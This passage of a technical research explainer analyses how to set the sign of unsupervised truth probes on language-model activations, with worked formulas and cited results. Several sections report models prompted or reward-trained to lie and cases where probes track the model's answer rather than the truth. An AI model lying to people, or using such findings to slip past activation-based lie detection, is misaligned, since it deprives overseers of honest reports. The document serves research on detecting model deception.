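These terms compare the probability the probe assigns to each compound with the probability it would have if its two statements were independent. Suppose p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.1 and p_and is 0.1. The "and" term is then (0.1 − 0.09)² = 0.0001. Flipping the probe gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which raises the term to (0.9 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.66. The loss can now distinguish the two signs, which the consistency and symmetric confidence terms can't do.

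The new terms might also replace the confidence term. In a forum comment, Burns at first doubted that rules about "and" and "or" could rule out trivial solutions without it, then edited the comment to say that the idea had a reasonable chance of working. A short calculation supports the edit. If a probe gives every text the same output k, the consistency term and the two new terms add up to

(2k − 1)² + 2(k − k²)²

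This loss is smallest at k = 0.5, where it equals 0.125. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, so the undecided probe no longer has the lowest loss.

The product p₁p₂ assumes the two statements are independent, but "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" are not. If a probe assigns each 0.5, the product gives 0.25 for the conjunction, although Paris can't be in both countries. Joining statements about unrelated facts avoids this.

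Training on compounds may not improve the direction. In the forum study, training CCS on single answers and both kinds of compound together, using the ordinary loss, gave accuracies on Llama 3 of 75.7% on single answers, 75.6% on conjunctions and 59.5% on disjunctions, much the same as before. Contrast PCA would no longer be an eigenvector problem if the new terms were added, so with that method the researcher has to compare the compounds after finding the direction.

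## Choosing the sign from the model's own answers

A researcher can also orient a probe by asking the model the target questions. For each question, the researcher checks whether the probe's answer matches the one, "Yes" or "No", to which the model assigns the higher probability. The researcher keeps the direction if the answers match on more than half of the questions and reverses it otherwise.

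Choosing the sign from the model's own answers requires no labels, anchors or compound statements. The answers can be wrong about many questions and still give the correct sign, because the sign is a single bit. The method can therefore work even though people read activations because they distrust the answers.

### When the answers give the right sign

Let a be the accuracy of the direction with the right sign, and c the accuracy of the model's answers on the same questions. If their errors are independent, the probe and the model agree as often as two probes with these accuracies would. If the errors are related, the probability that both are right and the probability that both are wrong change by the same amount, the covariance of the two being right. This adds one term to the formula for aligning two probes:

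agreement = ½ + 2(a − ½)(c − ½) + 2 cov

The covariance is positive if the probe and the model tend to fail on the same questions, and negative if one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

Suppose the direction is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the model's. If the model's answers are 70.9% accurate, the two agree on ½ + 2 × 0.3 × 0.209, or 62.5%, of questions, and the researcher keeps the right sign. If the answers are only 20% accurate, agreement is 32% and the researcher reverses a direction that already pointed the right way. With independent errors, the method fails when the answers are wrong more than half the time on the orientation set. If the answers are often wrong but right more than half the time, the method still works but needs more questions. At 62.5% agreement, about 85 unlabeled questions are needed for a 1% risk of a wrong sign, by an exact binomial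 calculation.

Related errors matter less when the probe and the model are both highly accurate. They must both be right on at least a + c − 1 of the questions, which is 50.9% in the first example, so they agree on more than half however their errors are related. The average accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported are too low to guarantee this. With CCS at 71.2% and calibrated answers at 67.2%, agreement would be 57.3% if the errors were independent, but 50% if the correlation between the two being right were about −0.17. That could happen if the probe did best on the questions the model answers worst.

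Shared errors can also help. For example, a correctly oriented probe might be 80% accurate while the model's answers are only 40% accurate. If the model also gets wrong every question the probe gets wrong, the two agree 60% of the time, so the probe keeps its correct sign.

If a model favours one answer, the researcher needs to correct for this first. The small model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "YES" to every question, so its agreement with a probe would only measure how many questions the probe put in the "Yes" group. The gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked the questions well. The researcher can move the cut-off on this gap until half the answers fall on each side, as Burns and colleagues did, or correlate the gap with the probe's scores and reverse the direction if the correlation is negative.

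### Answers misled by a prefix

This method relies on the model's own answers, which misleading prompts can make less accurate. When Burns and colleagues placed absurd answers before each prompt, including one that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS was 83.8%.

If the errors are independent, the measured accuracies imply 69.5% agreement without the prefix and 64.1% with it. The researcher would choose the same sign in both cases, but would need about 65 questions with the prefix, instead of 35, to keep the risk of a wrong sign below 1%. Even with the worst pattern of errors, agreement would be at least 54.7% when the prefix is used. These figures are averages over ten datasets, so the misled answers could still be mostly wrong on an individual dataset.

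The misleading prefix substantially lowered accuracy only for UnifiedQA. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%, but even without the prefix its answers are less useful for choosing the sign than UnifiedQA's answers with it. CCS was 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, so if its errors were independent of the model's, the two would agree on only 51.4% of questions. With 400 test questions, the risk of choosing the wrong sign would be about 29%, and getting it below 1% would take about 6,900 questions.

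The prefix test therefore doesn't show how well the method works on a model whose answers are mostly false. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie, because in 2022 they knew of no suitable evaluation.

### Models that answer falsely

Researchers have since built such tests. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven instruction-tuned models from 2024 to judge factual statements as "True" or "False". One prompt told the model only that it was an AI assistant. Another told it that it was a dishonest assistant that must always be deceptive, and asked it to assess the statement incorrectly.

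The table gives the accuracy of the models' answers on simple affirmed statements. The last column applies the agreement formula to a hypothetical direction that is 80% accurate under the deceptive prompt, with independent errors.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt, % | Accuracy, deceptive prompt, % | Expected agreement, deceptive prompt, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 92.2 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 | 78.6 | 67 |
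| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 | 60.2 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 | 59.8 | 56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 | 49.4 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 15.9 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 10.3 | 26 |

Long and colleagues describe the figures for deceptive instructions inconsistently, both as accuracy against the truth and as accuracy against the flipped label. The table uses the first reading because they also report that models reverse their answers when told to deceive.

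On that reading, the answers would give the right sign for four models and the wrong sign for two. Gemma-2-2B's answers carry almost no information. The result also depends on the statements. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-70B was 60.2% accurate on simple affirmed statements but 36.0% accurate on a set of more varied claims, so its answers would give an 80% accurate direction the right sign on the first set and the wrong sign on the second.

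Answers that are 10% accurate contain as much information as answers that are 90% accurate. A researcher who knew that a model was consistently lying could choose the sign that disagrees with its answers. But whether the model is lying is the same one bit that the researcher was trying to get from the answers.

Training can make a model lie more consistently than a prompt does. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded models for lying in a small game. The prompt contained a secret bit, and the user asked for it while claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for telling a rival the wrong value, and lost points for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. Each prompt came with a new code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the model could not succeed by favouring one letter.

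Over three training runs, Gemma-2-9B learned to tell allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time and to answer rivals falsely on every trial tested. A perfect truth direction would agree with almost all of the model's answers to allies and none of its answers to rivals. Choosing the probe's sign from rival trials would therefore give the wrong sign, and every answer would support it. On an equal mixture of ally and rival trials, agreement would be about 50%, so the answers could not determine the sign.

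Role-play usually affects only some topics. Suppose a model plays a conspiracy theorist who contradicts the facts on 30% of the questions. If its answers are 5% accurate on those questions and 95% accurate on the rest, they are 68% accurate overall. A direction that is 80% accurate then agrees with 61% of the answers, which is enough to give it the right sign. If the questions used to choose the sign all come from the 30% that the character gets wrong, agreement falls to 23% and the sign reverses. It is safer to ask the questions without the role-play, or to spread them over many topics.

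Misconceptions have the same effect, although nobody has told the model to deceive. If the model answers 20% of misconception questions correctly and 80% of the others, its overall accuracy stays above 50% as long as misconception questions make up less than half of the orientation set. A set such as TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, is therefore a bad choice for setting the sign this way, especially with a weak model.

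### Directions that follow the answer

In a second kind of failure, agreement is high because the direction tracks what the model is about to say instead of what is true. The end chosen as "true" then means "the model will say yes". If the direction predicts the model's answers perfectly, then a equals c, the covariance is c(1 − c), and the formula gives 100% agreement for every value of c, whether the model is right 71% of the time or 20%.

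High agreement between a probe and the model's own answers can be a warning sign. If the answers are 71% accurate, a perfect truth direction would agree with them only 71% of the time. A probe that agreed with them 95% of the time would share most of the model's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found signs of this in UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. CCS stayed accurate despite the misleading prefix when it used the encoder's activations. When it used the decoder's activations, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers fell. This would happen if the decoder probe partly tracked the answer the model was about to give, but the unfamiliar prefix may also have disturbed the decoder's activations.

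Another of their experiments shows that CCS can find more information than the model's output contains. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and placed the candidate answer in the middle of the text so that the output at the last word would carry little information. On Amazon reviews, calibrated answers read from that output were 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.7% for CCS. The sign could still have been chosen using those answers, because with the correct sign, CCS must agree with them on at least 65.3% of examples.

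In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu trained linear probes to read the secret bit from activations, using correct labels but only ally trials. On those trials the true value and the answer the game rewards are identical, so the labels fit both equally well. At the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, or 0.994 for the false answer. Training on both kinds of trial gave a probe with an AUROC of 1.000.

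That comparison shows that the activations still contained the true bit, but it doesn't offer an unsupervised remedy, because the second probe needed correct labels from the trials on which the model lied. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the input.

Jayabahu's probes did not always follow the model's answer. In some runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit, but their probes trained on allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In the models whose probes reversed at the final layer, the probes trained on allies recovered the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. These results, along with the one from UnifiedQA's decoder, are a reason to take the probe from a middle layer if the sign will come from the answers.

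Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied why probes and answers disagree. They trained linear probes with labels on the last layer of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and tested them on three datasets of questions and factual claims. They sorted the disagreements into three types:

- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident wrong answer where the probe is uncertain.
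- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the model each do better on different questions.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about the model's intentions.

The third type was common in only one dataset, CREAK, which consists of true and false claims. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. For GPT-J on a set of science questions, the probe was 88.6% accurate and the model's answers were 84.1% accurate. Combining their probabilities raised accuracy to 90.5%, which could not have happened if the probe only copied the answers.

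These results make it less likely that every accurate probe just follows the model's output, even at the last layer. They are weaker evidence about unsupervised probes, because labels train a supervised probe to disagree with the model's answers where those answers are wrong, and the CCS loss does not.

CREAK is also the worst case in their data for choosing the sign. GPT-J's answers there were 50.4% accurate, while the probe was 71.0% accurate. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 50.2% of questions, which is too close to 50% for any realistic number of questions to settle the sign. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and think that a better one would probably change the results on CREAK. Trying another wording is an easy first step when agreement is close to 50%.

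### Pushing activations along the direction

A researcher can also choose the sign by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction θ to its activations. The researcher does this while the model reads a statement, then asks it whether the statement is true. If the model calls more statements true when the multiple is positive and fewer when it is negative, the positive end of θ is the "true" end.

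Marks and Tegmark showed that pushing a model's activations along a direction can make it call false statements true. Of the directions they tried, the one from the average false activation to the average true one had the largest effect. They used labels to find that direction, so they already knew its sign, but the same experiment could reveal the sign of a direction found without labels.

The effect of pushing activations along θ has to be measured in the model's output. Schouten and colleagues pushed a premise's activations in Llama2-13b and measured the effect on a later hypothesis with a probe along the same direction. Pushing the premise towards "false" lowered the probability the probe gave to hypotheses that followed from it, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised the probability it gave to hypotheses that contradicted it. This is good evidence that the direction plays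 a part in the model's inferences, but it wouldn't determine the sign, because reversing θ reverses both the push and the probe's reading, and the two reversals roughly cancel.

Steering needs a control for the answer word, because a direction that raises the probability of "Yes" regardless of the question would look like a truth direction. The researcher can separate the two by asking half of the questions as "Is the following statement false?", since a push towards "true" should produce more "No" answers to these questions. The researcher should also push along random directions of the same length, as large pushes can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to truth.

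The bigger problem is that a direction can encode truth without having much effect on the answers. In the model that Jayabahu had trained to lie, the true bit could be read perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma-2-9B prompted to lie, Jayabahu measured the share of rivals who got a truthful answer when the bit was 1. Different pushes along the direction trained on both ally and rival trials moved this share between 37% and 52%, while pushes along the direction trained on ally trials moved it between 16% and 93%. The ally-trained direction tracked the rewarded answer, and it influenced behaviour more than the other direction, which was the better truth probe.

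Steering can also give the wrong sign, for the same reason as plain agreement. Suppose a lying model first computes whether a statement is true and then gives the opposite answer. A push towards "true" at an early layer would make it answer "false" more often, and the researcher would reverse a correct direction. Steering tests how the direction affects the answer, so it still assumes that the model reports what it represents.

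### Taking the sign where the answers are good

Choosing the sign this way is arguably not circular, because the model's answers only have to be accurate on the questions used to choose it. The researcher can then use the probe on other questions. Under the neutral prompt, the seven models tested by Long and colleagues judged simple affirmed statements with at least 94% accuracy. Choosing the sign under that prompt would avoid the reversals in the table above.

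The defence then depends on the same assumption as anchors, that a sign carries over to the targets. The average results on the Alice and Bob models supported this assumption. In practice, the main reason to trust a model's answers on a set of questions is that people have checked some of them, and a researcher could use those checked questions to choose the probe's sign directly.

Using the model's answers to choose the sign saves labels when the direction is weak. If a direction is 55% accurate, choosing its sign from labels alone takes about 540 labelled questions for a 1% risk of error. If the model's answers are 97% accurate, three labelled questions are enough to confirm, at the same risk, that the answers beat chance. The probe and the answers then agree 54.7% of the time if their errors are independent, so comparing them on about 610 unlabelled questions is enough to choose the sign.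 For a direction that is 75% accurate, 19 labels are enough without the model's answers, so the saving hardly matters.

A sign chosen in one setting can be reused in another only if the direction is reused too. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about lying to rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. Across 14 sets of instructions, the new probes had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained under a default instruction, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the instruction with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, but both were perfect on held-out ally trials, so testing them on trusted questions could not have distinguished them.

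Keeping the direction fixed isn't always better. Jayabahu tested directions trained on the game with a stated bit on a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. For the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC of these directions fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A sign chosen on questions with good answers is therefore most trustworthy when the target questions require the same kind of work and only the model's reason for answering falsely differs.

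### The same assumption in crowdsourcing

Statisticians worked on this problem long before truth probes existed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true responses. The method alternates between guessing the true responses and estimating each observer's error rates from those guesses. Crowdsourcing projects use the same model to combine answers from many workers.

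In the simplest model, worker i answers each yes-no question correctly with probability pᵢ. If we swap every true answer and replace each pᵢ by 1 − pᵢ, the model predicts the same responses. A group of workers who are right 80% of the time therefore looks the same as a group who are right 20% of the time on questions with the opposite answers. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers use to choose between the two: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers' average accuracy is at least half, or one particular worker is right at least half the time.

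Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, work with the covariance between classifiers that output 1 or −1. If two classifiers make independent errors within each class, their covariance is

(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies on "Yes" and "No" questions, and b is the share of "Yes" questions minus the share of "No" questions. When the classes are equally common, the covariance is twice the middle term of the agreement formula. The factor 1 − b² is always positive, so an excess of "Yes" or "No" questions can shrink the covariance but can't change its sign. On unbalanced questions, it is therefore safer to reverse a truth probe's direction when its covariance with the answers is negative than to count agreements. If a model always says "Yes", its answers have zero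 covariance with any probe, correctly showing that they can't be used to choose the sign.

With three classifiers, the covariances also determine how far each one's balanced accuracy is from chance. Suppose the classes are balanced and the covariances are 0.24 between the first and second classifiers, 0.30 between the first and third, and 0.20 between the second and third. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (2π₁ − 1)² = 0.36, so the first classifier has a balanced accuracy of either 80% or 20%, but the calculation doesn't determine which. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies a later version of the method to collider physics, still recovers accuracies only "up to a global sign".

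Parisi and colleagues resolve the sign by assuming that most of the classifiers beat chance. This is usually reasonable for human workers, who understand the questions and try to answer them. It doesn't work for a collection of unsupervised probes, because each probe's sign is arbitrary. After the researcher has aligned the probes with one another, either nearly all beat chance or nearly all fall below it, and adding more probes can't show which.

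The model's answers are different because the word "Yes" has a meaning that the researcher did not assign. Using them to choose the sign means making the third assumption, with the model as the one worker who does better than chance. A researcher could weaken this assumption by asking several models and assuming that most of them are right more than half the time. But models trained on similar text probably share misconceptions, so their votes are not independent.

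Parisi and colleagues also considered a "cartel", a group of classifiers that share a target other than the truth. They found that their method tolerates a small cartel better than majority voting does. Probes that follow the model's answers would form a cartel with those answers, and if most of the probes do, the cartel is no longer small.

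## Telling a wrong sign from a wrong direction

Any method for choosing the sign selects either θ or −θ. One of the two is a good truth probe if θ tracks truth, but neither is if θ tracks something else.

Suppose a direction detects whether a question mentions a person, which is unrelated to the right answer. Each sign is then right half the time. If the feature happens to match the right answer on 60% of the questions, one sign gives 60% accuracy and the other 40%. The better sign looks like a weak truth probe, but it still detects mentions of a person and is wrong whenever that feature and the truth differ. More labels will only make the researcher more confident in that sign.

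### Any yes/no feature can satisfy CCS

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss allows this to happen with any feature at all. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the right answer, the presence of a particular word or a coin toss. Now take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Its loss terms are

consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

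confidence = (min(h, 1 − h))² = 0

The confidence term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The "Yes" score is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so the probe reproduces the rule exactly, with the lowest possible loss.

The flipped truth probe is the special case in which h is 1 whenever the right answer is "No". Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, which form 512 mirror-image pairs. Choosing the sign picks one rule from a pair, which gives one of the ten bits needed to identify the right rule, and the loss gives none of the other nine.

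Their second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Flipping a probe's probabilities on any subset of questions doesn't change the symmetric loss, so one can turn any probe into another that follows a chosen rule with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Experiments are needed to determine which feature a linear probe finds in practice.

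### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, using film reviews. They built the usual contrast pairs, ending in "positive" or "negative", then added "Banana" after the label for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. All the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well on the unmodified reviews, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the random words were added. Contrast PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word. CCS results varied across 50 random starts, and a substantial number of them identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

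*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains how "Banana" can affect the difference between the two halves of a pair even though it appears in both. Suppose the model also represents a combination of the label and the random word, with a value of 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. Subtracting the "negative" half from the "positive" half then gives 2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination, because it averages zero over the "positive" halves and over the "negative" halves.

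Truth is also a combination of the label and something both halves of a pair share, because a text is true when its label matches the review's sentiment. Nothing in the contrast pairs identifies the right combination.

*Cluster-norm* proposes a partial fix. It groups the pairs by their average activation, which should reflect the random word but not the truth, then normalises each group separately. On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for contrast PCA, compared with 94% for logistic regression trained with labels.

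In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to each prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with. After the review, it included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, then a question asking for the model's own view, and then the final label. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened with Chinchilla after one mention of her opinion, but with the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL only after several.

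The effect may be weaker in other models. *Cluster-norm* found that Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With her opinion in the prompt, CCS was 56% accurate on Mistral-7B and contrast PCA was 68% accurate. It is also uncertain what the probes track. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether Alice's word matches the final label, with no representation of her opinion.

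Another experiment conveyed Alice's opinion through examples in the prompt instead of stating it on each question. In the examples, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics, so no single sign is right for both groups on those probes. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the other topics, because the probes might otherwise have come out reversed. This result is less secure than the others because *Cluster-norm* could not replicate it on three models.

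### Prominent features in newer tests

Random words and Alice are artificial distractions. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests with more ordinary ones, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was more correct. In one version, the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

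The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that opinions are more prominent in the model's activations. They also tried the *Cluster-norm* repair on the version with the professor, but it didn't appreciably help.

In the tests of combined probes, political leaning similarly displaced factual correctness. Canavan and colleagues also asked the model whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. With every method but one, the answers matched whether the comment was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was sexually explicit. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model its own earlier labels as examples.

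Wrong signs can't explain these failures, because Canavan and colleagues had already used the correct answers to give each unsupervised probe its better sign.

### When most answers are the same

Unbalanced answers can make the truth direction harder to find even when the data contain no distracting opinion. Normalisation removes the truth signal completely when every answer is "Yes" and weakens it when most are.

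Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to a share q of the questions, and that truth contributes 1 to a true text and −1 to a false one. The "Yes" texts then average 2q − 1 along the truth direction, and the "No" texts average 1 − 2q. After we subtract these averages, the difference between the two halves is 4(1 − q) for questions whose answer is "Yes" and −4q for the rest. The variance of the differences is

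16 q(1 − q)

Suppose the truth feature has a variance of 4 when the answers are balanced, 1.44 when 90% are "Yes" and 0.16 when 99% are. Contrast PCA picks the direction with the highest variance. If a distracting feature has a variance of 2, contrast PCA picks the truth direction until about 85% of the answers are "Yes", and the distracting feature's direction after that.

Imbalance also moves the cut-off. With 90% "Yes" answers, the differences average 0.4 for "Yes" questions and −3.6 for "No" questions. If other influences add scatter with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the "Yes" questions fall below zero. Accuracy is then 69%, compared with 98% for balanced answers. The AUROC is still above 0.99, so the direction is fine and moving the cut-off would recover most of the lost accuracy.

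Both kinds of damage occur on real data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) repeated some of the CCS experiments after removing some of the questions with one of the two answers. On film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. The fall in AUROC means the direction itself got worse. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the damage became considerable only at 10 to 90.

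The formula is symmetric, so mostly "No" answers should do as much harm as mostly "Yes" answers. But in tests on mathematics solutions, training only on correct solutions hurt CCS and contrast PCA, while training only on incorrect ones did not. This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so truth still varies after normalisation.

Canavan and colleagues also tested a naturally unbalanced task, finding malicious sequences of computer commands among safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing two numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Someone looking for rare wrongdoing will usually have similarly unbalanced data and won't know how unbalanced it is.

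### Symptoms and causes

These failures look different on labelled questions, provided the researcher computes the AUROC separately for each kind of question.

| What the labelled questions show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC well below 0.5 for every kind of question | Wrong sign | Reverse the direction |
| AUROC near 0.5 for every kind of question, so neither sign beats chance | The direction doesn't track truth | Find another direction |
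| High AUROC on affirmed statements, low on negated ones | The direction follows wording | Refit using pairs made of a statement and its negation, or try a later layer |
| High AUROC where the opinion in the prompt is right, low where it is wrong | The direction follows the opinion | Remove the opinion and refit |
| Random starts disagree in ways that no reversal fixes | Several features compete | Compare the starts on labelled questions |
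| High AUROC but poor accuracy | Misplaced cut-off, often from unbalanced answers | Move the cut-off |

The third row describes the polarity-sensitive direction that appeared with negated anchors. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that this direction dominates in early layers and that a more general truth direction replaces it by the middle layers, so using a later layer may help.

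Researchers can check for the opinion problem without labels by changing "Alice thinks it is positive" to "Alice thinks it is negative" and rerunning the probe on the same review. The review's sentiment hasn't changed, so a probe whose answer changes is following Alice's opinion. The same test works for any feature that researchers can edit without changing the right answer, but they have to suspect that feature first.

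It takes more labels to find out whether a direction tracks truth at all than to choose its sign. For a direction that is 75% accurate, 19 labels are enough to choose the right sign 99% of the time. But a direction with no information about truth will also score above 50% on those labels under one sign, and it gets at least 14 of the 19 right under that sign about 6% of the time. The 75% direction gets that many right only 67% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 1% risk of mistaking either for the other takes about 85 labels, by a normal approximation.

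If neither sign beats chance, the researcher can train a probe with labels on the same activations. If that probe succeeds on held-out questions, the activations contain the answers and the unsupervised direction missed them. In *Cluster-norm*'s tests on claims that invite misconceptions, for example, contrast PCA's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% when the prompt added instructions to take each claim literally and research it carefully. Logistic regression, which uses labels, scored 81% with both prompts, so truth was about equally easy to read from the activations with either prompt, and the added instructions changed only which feature was most prominent.

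The same reasoning applies to a probe that falls below chance on one kind of question. Jayabahu warns that a below-chance score alone doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth, and recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception exist.

Agreement between two unsupervised methods is much weaker evidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, as expected if both pick out the most prominent feature, whatever it is.

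### Truth and what people believe

No orientation set can show whether a direction tracks truth or what people believe, and human labels and anchors both have this limit. Suppose people are right about 95% of statements. A truth feature and a belief feature give identical answers on those statements, so they get the same sign and the same accuracy, however many labels the researcher collects. On the other 5%, the labels, which come from people, match the belief feature.

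Popular misconceptions that experts reject help a little because they can separate truth from popular belief, though not from expert belief.

Burns discusses this problem in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), a post that accompanied the original CCS paper. He guesses that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true", in which case there was no separate feature for the model's own view. He expects a model that knew more than people to represent its own view as well.

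Burns suggests telling the two features apart with questions so hard that only such a model could answer them. A feature for what people would say should give about 50% on these questions, while a feature for the model's own view should give confident answers. This test needs no labels, but it needs probes whose confidence reflects how certain the represented view is.

Current probes do badly on a related test. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and checked whether each method gave more confident scores to the mathematics. They measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics scores. This share is 50% if the method scores both kinds alike, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster near the middle. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the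 mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A probe that gives confident scores to claims with no answer may also do so for claims that people can't answer, although value judgements are not the same as very hard questions.

### How many truth-like features are there?

The plan depends on there being few candidates. Burns expects a model to consistently represent only a few truth-like features, and thinks researchers could list them by finding one, then searching for another whose scores are uncorrelated with the first. He imagines that choosing the right one would take one to three more bits, and that even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

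Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these beliefs is as consistent under negation as the truth. Burns answers that a model has little reason to consider what Bill Gates thinks on every question unless the prompt mentions him. The Alice experiments are compatible with both views because their prompts mentioned Alice. The two sides disagree about which beliefs a model represents when the prompt doesn't call for them, and the experiments did not test that.

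Roger's 2023 experiments, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, seem to count against a short list of candidate directions. Roger ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that choosing among them and their combinations would take at least 20 bits.

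But directions at right angles can still carry the same feature. Suppose true texts sit around (3, 3) and false texts around (−3, −3), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Each axis then separates true from false almost perfectly, and scores along the two axes have a correlation of 0.9 because both depend on whether the text is true. This fits Roger's own finding that removing a single direction, the one from the average false activation to the average true one, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy.

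Roger's result therefore shows that many directions are accurate, not that there are many truth-like features. It also doesn't solve the problem of listing those features. If truth and human belief agree on 95% of balanced questions, their correlation is also 0.9. A search that requires uncorrelated scores would therefore skip one after finding the other, while a search that only requires directions at right angles can return 20 near-copies of the same feature.

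## Reporting accuracy when the sign was chosen afterwards

Most published accuracies for CCS and contrast PCA assume the right sign, because the researchers chose it after comparing the probe's answers with the correct ones. If fewer than half of the answers matched, they reversed all of them. This gives the folded accuracy:

folded accuracy = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

A probe that gets 30% of the test questions right has a folded accuracy of 70%, and no probe can have a folded accuracy below 50%.

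Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. fold their accuracies this way, and Canavan et al. fold the AUROC. The CCS comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses the better of the two directions for each dataset, and also the best layer.

Folding is a fair way to measure how well a direction separates true from false. But folded accuracy is what someone would get if they already knew the right sign, and someone without labels would do worse on average.

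### Chance is no longer 50%

Suppose a probe carries no information, so it gets each of n balanced test questions right with probability ½. Its accuracy will fall a little above or below 50% by luck, and folding turns every shortfall into a gain of the same size. The accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and a bell curve's average distance from its centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The average folded accuracy is therefore

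chance level ≈ ½ + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = ½ + 1/√(2πn)

If the sign is chosen afterwards to give the higher accuracy, a useless probe that performs at chance will average 55.6% on 50 test questions and 52.0% on 400. Choosing the sign that gives the higher AUROC has a similar effect, with a useless probe averaging 0.523 on 200 true and 200 false statements.

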